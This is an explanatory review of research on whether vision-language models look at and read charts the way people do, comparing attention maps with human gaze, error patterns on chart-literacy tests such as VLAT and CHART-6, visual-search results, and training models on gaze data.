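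Charts need their own baselines. *Tell Me Without Telling Me* (2025) notes that saliency models built for natural scenes don't account for how people process visualizations, and *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026) adds that saliency models match fixations only weakly when viewers have a task. Beating a saliency model on a chart question is therefore a weak test. A map of where the text is would be a harder baseline to beat, since *Learning Visual Importance for Graphic Designs and Data Visualizations* (2017) found that people looked most at titles, captions and other text.

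The central baseline should also come from the same collection of charts. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (Kümmerer, Khanuja and Bethge, 2025) found that models trained to predict gaze on one dataset did about 40% worse on another. Training on more varied data did not fully close this gap, and much of what remained came from properties of the datasets, such as how strongly people favoured the centre.

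For the oil chart, the most demanding control would be the gaze of people answering a different question about the same chart, such as the price in February. They would also have looked at the line, the price axis and the month labels. If a model's map for the April-to-August question matches their gaze as well as it matches the gaze of people answering the April-to-August question, the match comes from the layout of the chart.

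## Do models look where people look when reading charts?

Two studies from 2025 tested this on the same model, ChartGemma, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Dong and Crisan found "reasonable alignment" between its saliency maps and the places people mark on a chart. Salamatian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.10 between its attention and people's gaze, the highest of the four models they tested.

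### Saliency maps and sketches

Dong and Crisan compared ChartGemma's maps by eye with sketches from Nobre and colleagues' study for the same questions. They give no score and don't count how many maps matched. They noticed that people who had answered correctly used the legend more consistently than the model, whose map highlighted it on some questions but not on others, such as one about a stacked area chart. These people were also better at tracing the shape of an area, such as a rectangle in a treemap.

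Both differences could come partly from the method. ChartGemma's image encoder mixes information between patches before passing them to the language model, so a patch in a coloured region may already contain the legend's information about that colour. The model could then use the legend without its later maps showing it. People who are explaining an answer have a reason to circle the legend even if they only glanced at it. People drawing with a mouse also naturally trace outlines, and a map made of square patches can't reproduce a thin outline.

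Dong and Crisan note that they had to pick a single map to represent the model, and that the choice of reference person also matters, because people mark charts in different ways and sometimes concentrate on the wrong part. They are therefore reluctant to treat the sketches as ground truth, as a Shared Interest score would. Using only people who answered correctly may not solve the problem of choosing a reference person. *Tell Me Without Telling Me* reports that on a pie-chart question, some people who attended to the same regions answered correctly and others answered incorrectly.

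The comparison with people also covers only one model. Dong and Crisan asked four open models to read Japan's average internet speed from a bar chart. All four linked the words "speed" and "Japan" to the same words printed on the chart. Only ChartGemma gave more weight to Japan's bar than to the others, and only ChartGemma answered correctly. LLaVA's answer seemed to come from its training rather than the chart.

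ChartGemma was the best of these open models, but it was much less accurate than the closed ones. In an abstract presented at the IEEE VIS conference, Dong and Crisan call its performance "on par" with much larger closed models. Their results for the 12 mini-VLAT questions average 58% for ChartGemma, 78% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 93% for GPT-4o. On four of the questions, ChartGemma was right in at most one run out of ten. In the same abstract, they claim only "preliminary evidence" that the maps can align with human reasoning.

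The oil question is still the most interesting case, because step-by-step instructions moved the map towards the April and August points and corrected the answer. But the instructions also repeated the names of both months, which alone might be enough to draw attention to them. A simple control would repeat the months without giving the steps. Another would give the steps for two different months, to see whether the map and the answer both change to match.

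### Attention and gaze

Salamatian and colleagues' dataset, ChartGaze, contains 4,638 gaze maps on 1,620 charts, recorded from 32 students. Just over half of the maps are for bar charts, and most of the rest are for line and area charts. Each map is paired with a yes/no question. GPT-4o wrote 4,162 of the questions from people's written summaries of the charts, and the other 476 come from ChartQA, a widely used set of chart questions. Many of the questions ask about a trend or about the highest or lowest value. The question appeared at the top left of the screen and the chart at the bottom, so that people would read the question before looking at the chart.

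There are as many maps as questions, so each map seems to record one person's gaze. This leaves no way to calculate a human ceiling for a question, and the researchers don't report one. Some of the readers probably also answered wrongly. When seven annotators answered a sample of 100 questions, any two agreed 84% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent, each was wrong on about 9% of the questions. The researchers removed faulty questions and poor recordings, but they don't mention removing gaze data from people who answered wrongly.

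They then compared the maps with the attention of four models that had not yet trained on the dataset.

| Model | Correct answers | Correlation with gaze | Histogram intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 46.6% | −0.08 | 0.27 |
| InternVL2-4B | 49.9% | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| InternVL2-8B | 50.9% | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| ChartGemma | 52.4% | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Three of the four correlations are slightly negative, so these models gave a little more attention to places where people looked less. But the models' accuracy makes this hard to interpret, because an attention map from a model that is guessing is weak evidence of how a model reads a chart when it succeeds. Tossing a coin for each of the 922 test questions would usually give a score between 47% and 53%, and no model scored higher. If ChartGemma knew some answers and guessed the rest, its score of 52.4% would mean that it knew roughly 5%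 of them.

The two InternVL2 models can read charts well enough to score 82% and 83% on ChartQA's own test, which also includes questions with answers other than yes or no. Something about the yes/no questions, or the way the researchers asked them, seems to have caused the models' poor results, but the researchers don't explain what.

Guessing can't fully explain the low correlations, though. When the researchers trained ChartGemma on the answers alone, its accuracy rose to 72% but its correlation stayed at 0.09. Noise in the human maps doesn't fully explain them either, since all four models reached a correlation of about 0.4 after training on gaze data as well.

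### Why the verdicts differ

The two studies have little in common apart from the model.

| | Dong and Crisan | Salamatian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Signal from the model | Attention multiplied by gradients | Attention weights alone |
| Layers of ChartGemma | Mainly layer 13 | Average of the first six |
| Words in the question | One chosen token | Average of all tokens |
| Human reference | Sketches made after answering | Gaze recorded while answering |
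| Answers | Open | Yes or no |
| Comparison | By eye | Correlation and two other scores |

The two studies used layers that don't overlap. Dong and Crisan chose layer 13 for how well its maps located the answer, whereas Salamatian and colleagues used early layers because earlier research had found that image and text information combine there. Salamatian and colleagues also tested their choice on TinyLLaVA, which answered best after training when they matched gaze to the first ten layers rather than to the last ten or to all of them. This result identifies a good place to apply training, but it doesn't show that an untrained model's early layers concentrate on the evidence. In Liu and colleagues' tests of LLaVA, the middle and later layers did so.

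Averaging attention heads can also hide one that matches gaze well. Suppose a map averages 48 heads, one of which correlates with gaze at 0.8. If the other 47 vary just as much but are uncorrelated with gaze and with each other, the average correlates with gaze at 0.8/√48, or 0.12, which is close to ChartGemma's score. Real heads resemble each other, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a map's correlation of 0.10 doesn't rule out a head that matches gaze closely.

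Gradients probably matter as well, because they should filter out attention sinks. Christian and colleagues note that in earlier work on image-only models, gradient-based maps predicted human attention better than the models' own attention did. Nobody has yet made this comparison on charts.

Sketches and gaze would give different scores even for the same person. Suppose the oil chart has 20 regions and only five get any attention.

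| | April point | August point | Price axis | Month labels | Title |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gaze | 15% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 20% |
| Model's map | 40% | 40% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The model's map correlates at 0.98 with the sketch and at 0.55 with the gaze. The reader looked mostly at text, as people usually do, and then marked only the two points needed to answer the question. This difference is large, but it alone would not bring the correlation down to 0.10.

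Finally, a person comparing two pictures forgives differences that would lower a correlation. They will probably count a bright spot next to the August point as a match and ignore a stray bright patch in the corner. Inspection can also overstate how well the pictures match, and Dong and Crisan didn't check whether a map looked equally well aligned with a sketch made for a different question about the same chart.

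The two results are compatible. ChartGemma's early-layer attention, averaged over everything, is almost unrelated to human gaze, but gradient-weighted attention in one later layer gives maps that look like what people draw. Neither study shows which measure better reflects how the model gets its answers.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The obvious remedy is to change one of these choices at a time, as Christian and colleagues did with encoders and decoders:

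1. Choose charts with two open questions each, where the two questions need different parts of the chart and ChartGemma usually answers both correctly.
2. Record the gaze of several people on each question, then ask all of them to mark the evidence they used, whether or not they were right.
3. From the same run of the model, make four maps: raw attention and gradient-weighted attention, each from layer 13 and from the average of the first six layers.
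4. Score every map against both the gaze and the marks. As baselines, use another person's data for the same question and people's data for the other question.
5. Show raters a map beside two sketches, one for each question, and ask which sketch belongs with it. Don't tell them how the map was made.

If layer 13 scores well with or without gradients, the choice of layer explains most of the disagreement. If all four maps match the marks and none match the gaze, the choice of human reference explains most of it. If the raters pick the right sketch only half the time, the apparent alignment came from the chart's layout.

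Part of this can be done without new participants, because Salamatian and colleagues have released their gaze data, Dong and Crisan have released their code, and anyone can download ChartGemma. Running layer 13 with gradients on the ChartGaze questions would show how much of the gap comes from the model's side of the comparison. For a fair test, the model would first have to answer the questions better than chance.

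The experiment should also test whether the most human-looking map matters for the answer, by hiding the regions each map highlights or switching off the attention heads that produce it. In the language models Pinier and colleagues studied, removing a group of heads that tended to attend where people looked less did up to 11 percentage points more damage than removing random heads, while removing the heads that followed human gaze did no more damage than removing random ones. Nobody has done the equivalent test on charts.

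### Asking models to point

*Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to choose a layer by using locations written in the model's output. The researchers recorded 58 people in 7,109 trials, 2,312 of them on charts. The other trials involved counting objects or searching for something in a photograph. People explained their reasoning aloud as they worked, and they could zoom in or place markers to track what they had counted. The models wrote their reasoning with coordinates for the parts of the image it referred to.

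The researchers turned each model's points into a map by placing a blurred spot on each one and adding an even background. They tuned the blur and the background on separate trials, so a model whose points are useless should score about zero bits per fixation. The table shows three models' scores before any training on gaze, along with their accuracy on ChartQA and the harder ChartQAPro.

| Model | ChartQA | ChartQAPro | Gaze score |
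|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 82.6% | 46.0% | 0.46 bits |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 89.2% | 57.4% | 0.04 bits |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 34.2% | −0.03 bits |

The human score was 1.97 bits, so people's data gave the places people fixated about four times the probability they would have on a map that spreads probability evenly. Qwen's points gave those places about 1.4 times the even map's probability. Only 27% of people's fixations were near one of Qwen's points, and only about half of Qwen's points were near a fixation.

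These models can answer many of the questions, unlike those in the ChartGaze comparison, but their points still match human gaze poorly. MiMo was the best of the three on charts and scored almost zero on gaze. It may read charts differently from people, or it may only be bad at giving coordinates. Giving coordinates is a separate skill, and the developers of Qwen3-VL trained it to point.

The gaze scores also combine all three kinds of task, so Qwen's score on charts alone could be higher or lower than 0.46. The human score of 1.97 may be inflated. For a related measure, the researchers used a person's odd-numbered fixations on an image to predict the same person's even-numbered ones. If they calculated the 1.97 the same way, it measures how well people predict themselves, and another person would probably score lower.

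### Does attention follow the question?

A chart's layout alone can make the map of where a model looks match people's gaze. A better sign of human-like reading is that the map changes with the task in the same way as people's gaze does. Zhang provides the clearest test of this so far, though on photographs rather than charts.

For each of the 4,887 scenes, Zhang had gaze data from ten people searching for an object and ten memorising the scene. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma 4 each gave 20 answers for each image under each instruction. Zhang kept the first five points of each answer and blurred them into a map. The table shows how well the maps from the search instruction correlated with people's gaze.

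| Model and scenes | Gaze of people searching | Gaze of people memorising |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, object present | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Gemma, object present | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, object absent | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Gemma, object absent | 0.40 | 0.22 |

Much of the match in the first two rows comes from the models and people both locating the target object. The prompt told the models to point to the object if it was visible, and people found it within two or three fixations. Scenes without the object are a better test, because a match there depends on where the object is likely to be, such as a bottle on a table rather than on the ceiling. The effect was smaller in those scenes but still present in both models.

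Zhang also subtracted each memorising map from the search map for the same scene. This removes what the tasks share, such as a tendency to look at the centre, and leaves the shift in attention between them. On scenes without the object, the models' shifts correlated with people's at 0.31 for Qwen and 0.25 for Gemma, and were in the same direction in about nine scenes out of ten.

This is good evidence that VLMs can predict how a goal changes where people look. They have also improved. *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?* (Lin, Ye and Lau, 2024) tested 13 earlier models on what people notice and where they search, and people did much better. But models still differ from people in some ways. In *Human-Like Attention?* (2026), people and models looked for a coloured shape among others. People found one of the harder-looking displays relatively easy, apparently because they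 could rule out many of the shapes at once. The models made more errors on it than on any other search for a combination of colour and shape. Looking for one series in a crowded scatter plot is a similar task, although the study didn't use charts or test models that reason before answering.

Zhang's result may not carry over to charts. A model can use knowledge of ordinary scenes to guess where a bottle would be, but not how high the August point is on a particular chart. It can learn from other charts where titles, axes and legends usually are, and because most questions require looking at those, it can match people's gaze well even if it ignores the question. Zhang's two tasks were also very different, whereas two questions about the oil chart would send people to many of the same places, leaving a much smaller shift in gaze for a model to predict.

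Zhang's models also only had to predict where to look, whereas a model answering the oil question has to read two prices and subtract them.

Researchers could run the same test on existing chart data. ChartGaze has an average of 3.6 questions for each chart summary that GPT-4o worked from, so they could take two questions about the same chart and subtract one map from the other, as Zhang did for two tasks. Salamatian and colleagues compare each map only with gaze for the same question.

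### Does the order match?

In Zhang's search task, when the scene did not contain the object people were looking for, the order of the models' points barely matched the order of people's first five fixations. The match was somewhat better when the task was memorising.

This may be partly because the instructions were to rank places from most to least likely, not in the order someone would visit them. A person starts from the centre of the screen and may check a nearby shelf before a more promising table on the far side. Qwen also often decided the object was absent before listing where it might have been, so its list wasn't a record of a search.

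Order should be more informative on charts because some steps depend on others. A reader has to find the August point before reading its height against the price axis, and in a chart with several lines, usually has to check the legend before following the right one. But people also look back and forth a lot, which makes order hard to score.

Sarch and colleagues' order score shows the problem. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether people tend to fixate earlier on the places that a model mentions earlier. Suppose someone answering the oil question looks at April, the axis, August, the axis, April and August. A model that mentions April, the axis and August, in the order the person first looked at them, scores only 0.33 because the person's return visits lower the score. When the researchers used half of a person's own fixations to predict the order of the other half, the average score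 was 0.19. A model's score of 0.15 would therefore be close to the human figure, even though it would seem to show almost no agreement on order. For charts, it would make more sense to count the moves that a question requires, such as from the August point to the price axis, and ignore how often the reader repeats them.

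## Do models and people make the same mistakes on charts?

If a model and a person read charts in the same way, they should tend to get the same questions wrong. Comparing their mistakes requires only their answers, so it also works for closed models. It is usually easy to tell whether an answer is wrong, whereas attention maps depend heavily on how researchers make them.

Equal accuracy is weak evidence that a model and a person read charts the same way. Suppose each answers 80 of 100 chart questions correctly. The person's mistakes might all be on stacked area charts and the model's all on scatter plots. A designer who tested the charts on the model instead of on people would then fix the scatter plots and miss the problems with the stacked area charts.

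### How many mistakes do they share?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It shows how far two readers get the same items right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two readers agree on a question when both get it right or both get it wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). For two readers who are each right 80% of the time, this is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. The table shows how κ changes with the number of shared mistakes when each reader makes 20 mistakes in 100 questions.

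| Shared mistakes | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as a copying rate when two readers are equally accurate. We would expect a κ of 0.69 if one reader copied 69% of the other's results and matched the rest only by chance.

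Geirhos and colleagues argue that consistent errors are necessary for a shared strategy but don't prove one, just as two different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list. However, two people who use the same method and make only careless slips would have a κ near zero, because their slips would fall on different questions. Researchers therefore need to compare a model's score with how consistent people are with each other. When Geirhos and colleagues tested object recognition on line drawings and on pictures with misleading textures, people agreed with each other well beyond chance. The image classifiers agreed with each other even more, but the consistency between classifiers and people was close to zero.

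The measure also ignores which wrong answer a reader gives. If two readers both get the price of peanuts in Seoul wrong, they count as agreeing, even if one misunderstood the stacked bars and the other looked at the wrong city. Klein and colleagues mention a variant by Goel and colleagues that compares the answers themselves and would be more informative for charts.

κ is very unstable on a short test. Suppose two readers each miss 3 of the 12 questions on mini-VLAT. If they share one mistake, κ is 0.11, and if they share two, it is 0.56. About one in eight such pairs would share at least two mistakes by chance. In Klein and colleagues' simulations, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. On the full VLAT, which has 53 questions, the interval would be more than 0.5 wide. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per reader. For charts, each trial should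 use a different question, because repeating the same 53 improves the estimate of the model's accuracy on each one but gives no evidence about others.

A large difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. If one reader makes no mistakes and the other makes some, κ is zero whichever questions the other gets wrong. On VLAT, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 99.7% and people score 65.5%, so κ can't exceed about 0.01, even if people also miss every question the model misses. For GPT-5.5, which scores 80.1%, the limit is 0.64. Klein and colleagues advise choosing tests on which accuracy is around 75%, and no higher than 90%. The best models now make too few mistakes on VLAT for it to show whether they fail on the same questions as people.

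### Six tests and eight models

The most thorough comparison of mistakes on charts is CHART-6, which Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*. They gave eight models 851 questions from six tests and compared the models' answers with people's. VLAT, CALVI (which includes misleading designs) and GGR (a short test of graph literacy) measure how well people read charts. HOLF and HOLF-Multi come from psychology experiments and use charts that a program generated from eight real datasets. The researchers recruited 50 people for the last test, a sample of ChartQA questions with numerical answers.

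Each model answered every question ten times. On HOLF, HOLF-Multi and ChartQA, an answer within 5% of the true value counted as correct, for people and models alike. The other tests required an exact match.

Much of what looked like poor chart reading by the models was a failure to answer in the right format. LLaVA-1.6-34B gave a valid answer only 32% of the time, and MatCha, the best model on this measure, did so 83% of the time. The researchers therefore analysed the results in two ways. On the ChartQA questions, GPT-4V was 26 percentage points less accurate than people when invalid answers were counted as wrong, and 6 points less accurate when they were left out.

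To compare mistakes, Verma and colleagues calculated the share of correct answers to each question for people and for each model, then correlated each model's shares with people's. They estimated the human ceiling from the agreement between two halves of the human data, adjusted for the halves' smaller size. The table shows the results for GPT-4V, the most accurate model, with invalid answers counted as wrong.

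| Test | Questions | People | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation with people's results | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGR | 13 | 1,135 | −58 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| VLAT | 53 | 1,135 | −12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| CALVI | 60 | 497 | −37 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| HOLF | 384 | 531 | −37 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| HOLF-Multi | 216 | 1,743 | −14 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| ChartQA sample | 125 | 50 | −26 | 0.34 | 0.89 |

(The paper gives the same gap and the same confidence interval for CALVI and HOLF, so one of them may be a copying error.)

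Some correlations were higher when only valid answers were counted. GPT-4V reached 0.63 on HOLF-Multi, and the much smaller Pix2Struct reached 0.51 on CALVI. But no model came near the ceiling on any test.

The ceiling depends partly on sample size. HOLF and the ChartQA sample have the lowest ceilings and only 10 or 11 human answers per question, compared with at least 60 on the other tests. The ceiling also measures how well one large group predicts another, which is much easier than predicting a crowd from one person. *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the share of people who answered each question correctly in the original VLAT study. If one person's chance of getting each question right equalled that share, the person's results would correlate with the crowd's at only about 0.5. This rough estimate ignores differences in skill, but it suggests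 that GPT-4V's 0.38 is fairly close to what a single reader might score. No individual would meet the ceiling of 1.00, although it is the right standard for a theory of the average reader.

The resemblance looked much stronger when the researchers grouped the questions by task, with people's accuracy and GPT-4V's correlating at 0.94 across six groups. People and the model can find a broad category, such as reading a value or doing arithmetic, equally hard but still miss different questions within it. Grouping by chart type instead gave a correlation of 0.40, which was not statistically significant.

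Multiple choice adds noise to all such comparisons. VLAT has 16 true-or-false questions, so someone who can't read the chart still has an even chance of being right on each. Two people with the same misunderstanding could easily get different results. Questions that ask for a number mostly avoid this problem, and an incorrect number may show what the mistake was. GPT-4V seemed to have particular trouble with multiple choice compared with people, but Verma and colleagues couldn't tell why.

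### Which gaps have closed?

The models in CHART-6 are now several generations old. In Pandey and Ottley's tests in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best VLAT score, 67.9%. A year later, Lee and colleagues found that six closed models beat the human average when the prompt asked for a direct answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 94.9%, and still scored 88.5% with randomized data. Seto and colleagues drew new charts and wrote new questions modelled on VLAT's. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.7% on these, GPT-5.2 Pro 91.1% and Claude Opus 4.5 79.9%.

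So the old gap in accuracy on ordinary charts has closed, and the best models are now far ahead of the average person.

The models' remaining mistakes don't look much like people's. The table shows some of the largest differences in Seto and colleagues' results, with human figures from the original VLAT.

| Question | People | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
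| Find the extreme value on a stacked area chart | 97% | 0% | 0% | 35% |
| Read a value from a scatter plot | 85% | 0% | 33% | 7% |
| Compare two regions on a shaded map | 92% | 96% | 1% | 100% |
| Read a value from a stacked area chart | 15% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Compare two values on a stacked area chart | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows suggest that these models don't share the misunderstanding Nobre and colleagues found in people, who often read each layer of a stacked chart as if it started from zero.

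The first two rows are less convincing. Nobody has tested people on the new charts, and when three models from different companies nearly always give a different answer from the official one, the official answer may be wrong or the question badly worded. The third row is harder to dismiss because two of the models had no trouble with the question.

It is less clear whether models have caught up with people on misleading charts. In Pandey and Ottley's tests, the best model score on CALVI's misleading questions was 30.0%, against a human average of 39%. Seto and colleagues asked newer models to list everything misleading about a chart, and included 285 charts from which they had removed the misleading elements. On these, Claude Opus 4.5 gave 250 false positives, GPT-5.2 Pro gave 418, and Gemini 3 Flash gave 625, which is more than two per chart. The most common false positive was that something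 was too small, which is partly a matter of taste. No people did this task, so the results don't show whether models are worse at it than people.

Verma and colleagues acknowledge that newer systems, such as Claude Fable and GPT-5.6, can solve many complex chart problems, but say that without careful comparisons, it remains unclear whether they do so in human-like ways.

### Mistakes that aren't misreadings

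A model can also get a chart question right or wrong for reasons unrelated to how it reads charts. VLAT has been public since 2016, so its questions and answers may be in the training data. A model that had memorised them would make few mistakes even if it read charts poorly. For this reason, Seto and colleagues kept the answers to their new questions private during testing.

General knowledge is harder to rule out, because a model can use it on a chart it has never seen. Lee and colleagues tested models on charts that contradict well-known facts, and several models usually gave the real-world answer. To find out whether these models had misread the charts, the researchers repeated the test in two other ways. They replaced names that identified the subject with neutral labels, so that the models could not draw on facts about it. They also asked the questions without any chart, to see which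 facts the models could supply on their own.

| Model | Chart's answer, neutral labels | Chart's answer, real labels | Real-world answer, no chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 91% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75% | 49% | 85% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73% | 38% | 63% |
| Grok 4.3 | 34% | 17% | 64% |

Qwen could read most of the charts, but its score fell by almost half when the labels referred to facts it could recall, so it would be wrong to count those errors as misreadings. Grok scored poorly even with neutral labels, so much of its problem was with reading the charts. Gemini recalled the facts more accurately than the other models but still answered from the chart, as people mostly did.

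Telling the models to trust the chart helped most of them, but not GPT-5.5. On one question about the revenue of IBM and Facebook, GPT-5.5 gave the chart's answer 97% of the time with the ordinary prompt, but only 29% of the time when told to treat the chart as the truth. Qwen3-VL-32B followed the chart more often when told to put facts first. Its answers also became much longer and began by describing the chart, which may explain the change.

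Prompts also affect how models answer ordinary chart questions. On VLAT, asking for an explanation raised Grok 4.20's score from 37.9% to 75.0% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 89.4% to 83.4%. In pilot tests, Pandey and Ottley found that models never skipped a question unless the prompt explicitly said they could. With that instruction, Gemini 1.5 Pro skipped 22.5% of questions and the other models skipped 7–8%. Seto and colleagues instead told models to guess when unsure. The same difficult question could therefore be skipped in one study and answered correctly by chance in the other.

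The software that marks the answers can make correct answers look like mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 often discussed every option instead of giving a single letter, and Seto and colleagues' program marked such answers wrong even when Claude had reached the right conclusion. Claude's reported score of 79.9% is therefore probably too low. When they added a worked example to the prompt, Claude's score fell to 57%, while the other two models still scored above 90%. An error pattern like this depends on the model, the prompt and the marking program together, so not all of it should be attributed to how Claude reads charts.

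### Judging, sorting and rating charts

Graphical-perception experiments test a simpler skill than answering chart questions. They measure how accurately people judge visual quantities, such as the relative heights of two bars. In 2024, Guo and colleagues gave VLMs tasks of this kind. According to Pandey and Ottley, the models reproduced human judgements well, especially for relative comparisons and trends. Around the same time, Bendeck and Stasko found that GPT-4's score on VLAT was only in the 16th percentile of human scores. Pandey and Ottley consider the two results compatible because VLAT requires many skills besides perceptual judgement.

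Another basic skill is recognising the type of chart. In *Do Vision-Language Models See Visualizations Like Humans?*, Gyarmati, Klaffenböck and colleagues (2025) had 13 models classify 305 figures from visualization research papers by purpose, number of dimensions and how they encoded data, then compared the results with experts' labels. The models usually recognised the purpose and could tell when a figure was two-dimensional. They did moderately well with bars, lines and points, but often misidentified grids, networks and small symbols that encode several values at once. Larger models weren't consistently better.

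Figures that the experts found hard to classify were generally harder for the models too, but the models also did badly on many that the experts found easy. The models could leave a category blank but rarely did, and 7 of the 13 never left a figure's purpose blank. Some of the disagreement may be about definitions rather than perception. The models received only written descriptions of the categories, with no example images, while the experts who labeled the figures used a scheme developed on figures from the same collection.

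Ratings are harder to compare because they have no correct answer. Shao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?*, had GPT-4V take the place of participants in six published experiments. They also asked five visualization experts to predict the human results and say how confident they were. GPT-4V's ratings supported three of the five conclusions that the experts had predicted with high confidence, but only one of the other twelve, which makes the ratings less useful to designers, who need them most when experts are unsure.

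In one of these experiments, people and GPT-4V rated how well a line fitted the points on a scatter plot, from 0 to 100. People's ratings mostly ranged from 45 to 90, and GPT-4V's from 70 to 85. As the points became more scattered, people's ratings fell quickly at first and then more slowly, while GPT-4V's barely changed at first and then dropped sharply. Shao and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4V simulate 24 people by describing their age, gender and education, but this hardly affected its ratings.

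Here too, the model could answer from general knowledge instead of reading the chart. In an experiment on how to display missing data, the researchers removed the charts and asked GPT-4V a general question about how people would respond. Its ratings then matched the human result, which it may have known from its training data. In another experiment, making the charts grey hardly changed its ratings, even for heat maps, where people rely on colour. GPT-4V is an old model, and newer ones may use the image more. But it is still worth repeating the test without charts on any model meant to stand in for human readers, because a rating that stays the same without the chart isn't evidence about the chart's design.

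### Visual search

Visual search is a finer test because psychologists know a lot about what makes it hard for people. A red shape among blue ones seems to pop out, however many blue ones there are. People take longer as the number of shapes grows when only a combination of features sets the target apart, as with a red square among red circles and blue squares.

Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, gave such tasks to several models and 90 people. People usually find the target given enough time, so the researchers limited their viewing time (for example, to 1.5 seconds) and compared accuracy. Readers had to say which quarter of the image contained the target, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

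GPT-4o reproduced several human patterns. When it had to find a digit in a different colour from the rest, it was right 85% of the time, with no decline as the number of other digits rose to 99. When it had to find a 2 among 5s of the same colour, its accuracy fell as the number of 5s rose. People notice a shaded ball more easily when it seems to be lit from below, probably because light usually comes from above. GPT-4o also found these balls more often, 73% of the time compared with 55% for balls that seemed to be lit from above. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some of the same patterns more weakly, while Llama 3.2 did poorly on most of the tasks.

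*Human-Like Attention?* is a larger study, with 1,250 people and three small Google models. Readers had to say whether a display of 4 to 256 shapes contained a plain yellow square, or a cube in the three-dimensional version. Across 18 kinds of display, the models' error rates correlated with people's error rates at 0.82 and with people's response times at 0.91.

But two of the conditions ranked in the opposite order of difficulty for models and people. In one, the yellow square was among yellow circles and blue squares. The other, which people find easier than it looks, also had blue circles. If people rule out everything blue, a display of 128 shapes leaves 65 to check in the first condition and 43 in the second. The models made more errors in the second, so they don't seem to use this shortcut. The correlation can be 0.82 despite this reversal because most of it comes from the large difference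 between easy and hard displays. *Human-Like Attention?* also points out that similar shapes may be hard for any observer to tell apart, so models and people can have trouble with the same displays without using the same method.

The models also differed from people in how they responded when the square was absent. People took longer and made fewer mistakes when it was absent than when it was present. On the hardest displays, the models tended to give the same answer whether it was there or not. In one three-dimensional condition with 256 objects, they missed the square up to 79% of the time when it was present but were almost always right when it was absent. Their accuracy on displays without the square would therefore greatly overstate their ability to do the task.

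These models answered immediately, while people took extra time on hard displays. A model that reasons first might do better, but *Human-Like Attention?* cites a 2026 study by Wick that found a similar reversal in reasoning models, measured by how many tokens they produced before answering.

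## Does training a model on human gaze make it reason better?

Comparing a finished model with people shows how similar they are, but not whether the similarity helps the model. A more direct test is to train one model on answers and gaze, and an identical model on answers alone. If attending to where people look helps a model read charts, the first model should do better. Two studies have tried this with charts. Salamatian and colleagues trained models' attention weights to match gaze maps. Sarch and colleagues used people's fixations as a guide to train models to write reasoning that points to places in the image.

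### Adding gaze to the loss

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The usual language loss is high when the model gives the correct words a low probability. Salamatian and colleagues added a second term for differences between the model's attention and the gaze map:

total loss = language loss + (1/N) Σ wᵢ(Gᵢ − Aᵢ)², where wᵢ = 1/(1.1 − Gᵢ)

Gᵢ is the gaze map's value at pixel i, Aᵢ is the model's attention there, and N is the number of pixels. The weight wᵢ makes errors count more where people looked most. If both maps run from 0 to 1, the weight is 10 at the gaze map's peak and 0.91 where nobody looked. Suppose people looked most at the August point on the oil chart and the model's attention there is 0.4. The error of 0.6 adds 10 × 0.36 = 3.6 to the sum. The same error in a blank corner, where the model's attention is 0.6 and the gaze is zero, adds only 0.33.

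The researchers trained four models on ChartGaze, their set of yes/no chart questions with gaze maps, with and without the second term.

| Model | Correct, answers only | Correct, answers and gaze | Correlation with gaze, answers only | Correlation with gaze, answers and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLLaVA-450M | 62.6% | 63.8% | −0.05 | 0.39 |
| InternVL2-4B | 63.9% | 65.5% | −0.03 | 0.40 |
| InternVL2-8B | 65.4% | 67.9% | −0.02 | 0.42 |
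| ChartGemma | 72.5% | 72.7% | 0.09 | 0.44 |

InternVL2-8B's accuracy rose the most, by 2.56 percentage points, or about 24 of the 922 test questions. The correlation between ChartGemma's attention and human gaze rose more than fourfold, but its accuracy hardly changed. Salamatian and colleagues suggest that ChartGemma had already learned from the 122,857 charts in its earlier training how to distribute its attention effectively, even if the resulting pattern is harder for people to interpret. If so, a model doesn't need human-like attention to read charts well. However, ChartGemma's accuracy varied so much over three training runs that the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a point or two.

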